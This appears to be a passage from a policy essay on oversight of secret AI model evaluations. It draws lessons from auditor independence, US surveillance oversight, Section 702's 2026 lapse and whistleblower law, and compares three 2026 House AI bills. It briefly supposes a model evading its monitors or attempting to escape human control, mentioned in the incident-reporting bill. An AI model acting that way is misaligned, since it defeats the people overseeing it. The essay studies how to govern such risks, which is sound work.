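Another remedy is to have developers pay into a common fund and someone else choose the auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own private auditors to measure their pollution. Under that system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true level was typically higher.

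For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and sent inspectors to repeat some of the readings. Later, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

This is good evidence that changing who hires and pays an auditor can help, but the researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to know how much each change helped. The repeated readings may have been essential. A second evaluator of an AI model could rerun a test in the same way, but could not directly measure the chance that the model will one day evade its monitors.

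Both parts of the remedy have drawbacks. If the fee is voluntary, a company that dislikes an audit can stop paying, so the fee probably has to be required by law. Whoever sets the fund's budget could still use it to pressure the auditors. Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors, but few organizations can test a frontier model, and some of those will have worked for a rival or will lack the necessary clearance. If only two remain, developers will usually know what to expect.

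Whoever assigns the auditors gains power over them. If a White House official assigns them, auditors will worry about pleasing the White House instead of the company. An assigning office could reduce this danger by publishing its list of qualified auditors and choosing from it by a lottery that both the developer and the auditors can check.

### Fixed terms and a right of access

A fixed-term contract protects an auditor without requiring a new agency. In the earlier example, if the developer could not end the contract for three years, only two years of income would be at risk, and the expected cost of a harsh report would fall from $4 million to $1.6 million. Because a developer could be stuck with a poor auditor, the contract should allow dismissal for proven incompetence or a leak, with an outside arbitrator deciding whether the reason is genuine.

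Fixed terms are harder to secure for government reviewers. The privacy board's six-year terms did not protect its members from dismissal. After *Slaughter*, the president could almost certainly dismiss at will the members of an executive-branch panel that could block a model's release, because the panel would be enforcing the law against private companies. Members of an advisory panel have a better chance of protection, but the panel would have less power.

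Congress could instead place the reviewer in the legislative branch. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot remove him. A reviewer of AI evaluations with similar status could investigate and report, but under existing Supreme Court decisions it could not enforce the law. The executive branch might also resist handing over the classified material the reviewer would need.

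Another response to *Slaughter*, which the Congressional Research Service suggests, is to require a quorum or a supermajority before an agency can act. This can restrain a regulator, because a president who empties its seats also stops it from making rules. But the same requirement lets a president stop a watchdog's oversight by emptying its seats, as the privacy board's history shows. An AI review body should therefore let any remaining member continue existing inquiries, open new ones and publish findings, provided each report states how many members took part.

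A statutory right of access would stop a company from ending a review by withdrawing its cooperation. The European Commission already has such a right over the most capable models. A US law could require developers to give an assigned reviewer access to the model, the test records and the staff who ran the tests. Companies would object to the cost and the risk of leaks, and lawmakers would have to update the law as new kinds of record appeared.

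Lawyers can also narrow a right of access by how they interpret it. Inspectors general had a statutory right to "all records" of their agencies, but in 2015 the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that this did not always include wiretap, grand jury and credit information. Congress passed a law to strengthen the right in December 2016. An AI reviewer could not wait that long, so the law should let the reviewer challenge a refusal before a judge who must rule within days, while the developer holds back the release.

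## Giving closed findings consequences

A reviewer with full access and secure tenure can still achieve nothing if nobody has to act on the findings. The surveillance court can refuse an application on its own authority, but an inspector general or the privacy board has to persuade someone else to act. The table lists the possible consequences of a secret finding and who can initiate each one.

| Consequence | US surveillance | AI reviews under Executive Order 14409 |
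| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal, or approval with conditions | Surveillance court | Nobody under the order, though officials may use other laws |
| Order to correct a fault | Surveillance court | Same |
| Report to legislators | Justice Department, intelligence agencies, inspectors general, privacy board | Nobody has to make one |
| Public summary | Director of National Intelligence | Nobody has to publish one |
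| Appeal | The government, or a company that receives a demand for data | Nobody |
| Expiry of the power | Congress, by letting the law lapse | The president can revoke the order |

Companies seldom use their right to challenge a surveillance demand. Yahoo did in 2008, arguing that an early version of the Section 702 programme was unconstitutional. It lost in the surveillance court and again on appeal, and the government had threatened to seek fines of $250,000 a day if Yahoo kept refusing. The public did not learn of Yahoo's role until 2013. An AI developer would have a stronger motive to appeal, because a restriction on its model would reduce its sales.

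### Telling Congress in secret

Intelligence agencies have to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed, and members can then question officials, cut a programme's budget or change the law. Members usually need expert help and the support of colleagues to do any of this well, and secrecy makes both harder to get.

In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on the NSA's warrantless wiretapping. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney, he said he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme because he could not consult staff or lawyers. He kept a sealed copy. The administration could truthfully say that it had briefed Congress, even though Rockefeller had no means to judge what he heard.

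Ten years later, Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir", and added "not wittingly". Wyden knew about the telephone-records programme but could not publicly contradict Clapper without revealing it. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, but colleagues can discipline a member who reveals secrets that way. The Senate has rarely used its procedure for publishing classified information, in which the Intelligence Committee votes to publish and the full Senate decides if the president objects.

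The 2024 law that renewed Section 702 let some members of Congress attend the surveillance court's proceedings. The Record obtained the list of about two dozen people allowed to attend, which includes the party leaders in each chamber, the senior members of the intelligence and judiciary committees, and designated staff. When the access began in January 2025, Senators Chuck Grassley and Mark Warner said they had not attended the training for it.

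Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told The Record that visitors would not see everything, because officials and the court's staff often settle difficulties before a hearing. A former official also worried that visitors might accidentally leak something. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center expected more from another part of the 2024 law, which requires the government to send transcripts to the relevant committees. Far more members can read a transcript than attend a hearing, and readers don't have to rely on a colleague's memory. An AI review body could likewise send a committee the reviewers' written questions and the developer's answers, so the committee could see which points the reviewers had pursued and which they had not.

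### How Section 702 lapsed

Congress has set an expiry date each time it has renewed Section 702. The 2024 renewal lasted two years, so the power was due to end in April 2026. Congress could not agree on a longer renewal and passed short extensions instead, the last for six weeks from 30 April.

Democrats then turned against an extension when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Seven Republican senators had also voted to block debate on a bipartisan deal, Bullis (2026) reported in *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done*. ABC News' *House fails to pass short-term extension of FISA* (2026) reported on 11 June that the House had failed to pass another short extension, and the law expired the next day.

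Collection continued because the 2008 law keeps existing court approvals in force until they expire, and the court had approved a year of surveillance in March. The Congressional Research Service explains that the court still supervises the programme and that companies must still comply with demands the government made before the repeal. They can challenge those demands in the court, which can hold them in contempt if they disobey its orders. In 2008, after Section 702's temporary predecessor expired, the court held that demands made under that law remained in force and that it could still enforce them.

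The approval expires on 17 March 2027. After that, the government will generally need a separate court order, based on probable cause, for each target. It had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, according to an official estimate cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. The court received 257 applications for individual surveillance and searches that year, so neither the court nor the Justice Department could handle more than a small fraction of the targets individually.

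In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the power. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. As of 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include it, and no decision had been reported by early December.

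### Does an expiry date help or endanger?

Supporters of expiry dates argue that officials who need Congress's vote have to answer its questions. The events of 2026 partly support this. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants renewal before January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. He warned that "it's going to be a very different 702" if Congress waits until next year. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Wyden, who wants agents to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages, said he had never felt so close to real reform. Both men expect the lapse to give reformers more leverage.

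More than 25 civil society groups objected on 12 November to adding the renewal to the defence bill without a proper debate and vote. As their complaint suggests, a deadline can lead to a rushed vote on a large bill that members feel they have to pass.

The three officials warned that delay would risk the lives of troops and people in the United States. The government has also said that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That figure shows how often analysts use the information, but not how much of it they could get elsewhere. Still, losing the power would be a real danger, since the privacy board's members unanimously found the programme valuable in both 2014 and 2023. There is little public evidence that the lapse has done harm so far, but collection has not yet stopped.

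Expiry could also lead to surveillance without the court's oversight. On 6 June Senators Tom Cotton and Grassley urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies identify the targets they might lose. They also asked for a draft executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap "if necessary", according to the Congressional Research Service. Such an order would invite a legal challenge, because Congress passed the 1978 Act to stop presidents from approving this kind of surveillance on their own.

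The lapse has worked poorly as a response to the court's findings. The court found serious compliance problems in March, but the June vote failed largely because of Pulte's appointment. The Senate might have got the court's unpublished opinion if it had made publication a condition of the April extension instead of only requesting it.

Section 702's expiry date gives intelligence agencies a reason to cooperate because they want to keep the law. A developer might be glad to see an AI review law expire, and would then have a reason to stall. It would be better to put an expiry date on each model's approval. If approval lasted a year, or until the developer substantially changed the model, the developer would have to return with new evidence to keep selling it.

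### Legal routes for intelligence whistleblowers

An insider may know about a problem that reviewers have missed or officials have ignored. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees and contractors take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. The Act gives the inspector general 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible, and the head of the agency another seven to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee can go to the committees directly, but first has to notify the inspector general and follow the agency head's security instructions.

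Officials can obstruct this route. In 2019 an inspector general judged that a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine was urgent and credible. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Congress received the complaint about six weeks after an employee filed it, and only because the inspector general had told the committees that it existed. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020.

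Fear of punishment also leads some people to avoid the official route. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, took concerns about waste and surveillance to congressional staff and Pentagon investigators, and later spoke to a newspaper reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, but the case collapsed and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Federal law now bars reprisals against intelligence employees who use the approved routes. Congress did not extend the main protections to contractors such as Edward Snowden until 2018, and none of these laws protects people who give classified documents to a journalist.

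Some insiders also expect the officials who receive their complaints to do nothing. By 2013 the surveillance court had approved the telephone programme and the intelligence committees knew about it, so an employee who thought it unlawful would have been complaining to people who had already accepted it. Snowden's leak succeeded partly because it reached judges and legislators who had never considered whether the programme was lawful. But he also took many documents about foreign intelligence that were unrelated to Americans' telephone records, and a leaker has little control over who reads such material.

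### Legal routes for AI company employees

Ordinary whistleblower laws may not protect AI company employees who report that a model was released after a weak test. These laws mostly cover reports of crimes or regulatory violations, and such a release may break no law. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter in June 2024. A month earlier, journalists had revealed that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose their vested shares if they criticized the company. OpenAI then dropped those terms.

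California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no other law. They can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a software engineer who happened to notice that a weapons filter was off might not qualify.

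OpenAI proposed federal protection for whistleblowers in a policy blueprint it published in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading of that blueprint, objects that this protection depends on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI does not define. Employees need to know before speaking whether the law will cover their disclosure, so leaving the term undefined may deter the people the law is meant to protect.

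Classification further limits where employees can report. An employee who learned a model's score on the government's secret cyber benchmark could not safely give it to a state attorney general who lacks clearance. The law should name at least one cleared recipient outside both the company and the agency that ran the test, such as a legislative committee's staff. It should also let the employee report to that recipient if the review body has not replied within a fixed time, perhaps 14 days.

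### Deadlines and appeals in AI reviews

Executive Order 14409 requires no report to Congress or outside audit and gives developers no appeal. De Mooy proposes that every decision come with written reasons, and that developers be told what would end a restriction and be able to appeal to a different government authority. A different authority is important because the official who made a decision has a reason to defend it. If the reviewers failed to report on their work, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. Repeated failures would force Congress to decide whether to renew the scheme.

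De Mooy would also let the developer release its model if the government had not finished by the deadline, unless officials invoked a specific legal power. This would keep a review from becoming an indefinite ban, but an understaffed agency could miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through. Khan raises the same concern about OpenAI's blueprint, which requires a government evaluation before release but lets the developer proceed if the evaluators run out of time.

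One way to reduce the risk is to stop the clock while the developer owes the reviewers documents or access. The reviewers could also get one extension of, say, 15 days if they told a congressional committee in writing what they still needed to test.

Developers disagree about whether a failed test should stop a release. Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluator could not block a model. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

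### The AI bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in early June. De Mooy describes it as an attempt to use disclosure, independent audits and security testing to make up for the order's lack of accountability. Obernolte followed it in July with a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

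The FRONTIER Act sets its strictest rules for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would send its findings to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not soften or withhold them first. The department could revoke the licence of an assessor that approved a model with inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. This would give assessors a reason to be strict, although developers would still choose and pay them.

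Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would publish a redacted version of each assessment. If federal or state law officers thought a redaction too broad, they could ask the department to compare it with the full text and rule within 30 days. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint provides no one to settle such disputes. The Act would not let researchers or journalists start a challenge themselves, and it would exempt the assessments held by the department from freedom-of-information requests.

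If an assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could order the model suspended or restricted. The Secretary would have to give written reasons and state what would end the order. A developer that broke the assessment rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, gives the shutdown power to the Homeland Security Secretary. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, so a company could be refused without being given reasons. The developer could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. This process is faster than the one Anthropic faced in June,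 when the export controls lasted more than two weeks.

Moran's own bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), deals mainly with reporting. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, stolen models and attempts by a model to escape human control. If a report showed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, the department would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. Only two of the ten places are reserved for the minority party, because the bill includes the chairs of six committees but not their senior minority members. An administration whose party controlled Congress would therefore report mostly to members of its own party.

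Moran's bill also bars governments from using the reports to regulate a developer or take enforcement action against it, except to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty. This should encourage developers to report candidly, but it also makes the conduct they report harder to penalize.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power over a model | Suspend or restrict it if a catastrophe is imminent | Slow it or shut it down after an incident | None |
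| Report to Congress | Yearly anonymized figures on safety incidents | A report on each order | Notice to ten leaders, within 48 hours if urgent |
| Appeal | Allows for an order to be set aside or suspended | Reconsideration, then a federal appeals court | A hearing before any fine |
| Outside audit | Yearly, plus six-monthly assessments of the largest developers | None; the government checks compliance | None |
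| Latest known step | Text dated 22 July | Announced 23 July | Sent to committee 25 June |

The dates for the last two bills come from Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). In August, Rep. Ted Lieu was still urging Congress to pass his bill before the end of the year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). None of the four proposals appears to have become law by early December. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

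The bills would treat the same secret finding differently. Suppose an assessor tests a model already on sale and finds that it could disable the computer systems of a hundred hospitals. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, congressional leaders could know within days, but the bill would not give anyone the power to restrict the model. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the finding alone would not justify a shutdown, because the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything in structured testing. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act before anyone was hurt, for example by limiting the model to hospital security teams. But its yearly report to Congress covers incidents, so it would omit a danger that testers caught in time. Adding the 48-hour notice to the FRONTIER Act would fix this, provided the notice went to the senior members of both parties on each committee.
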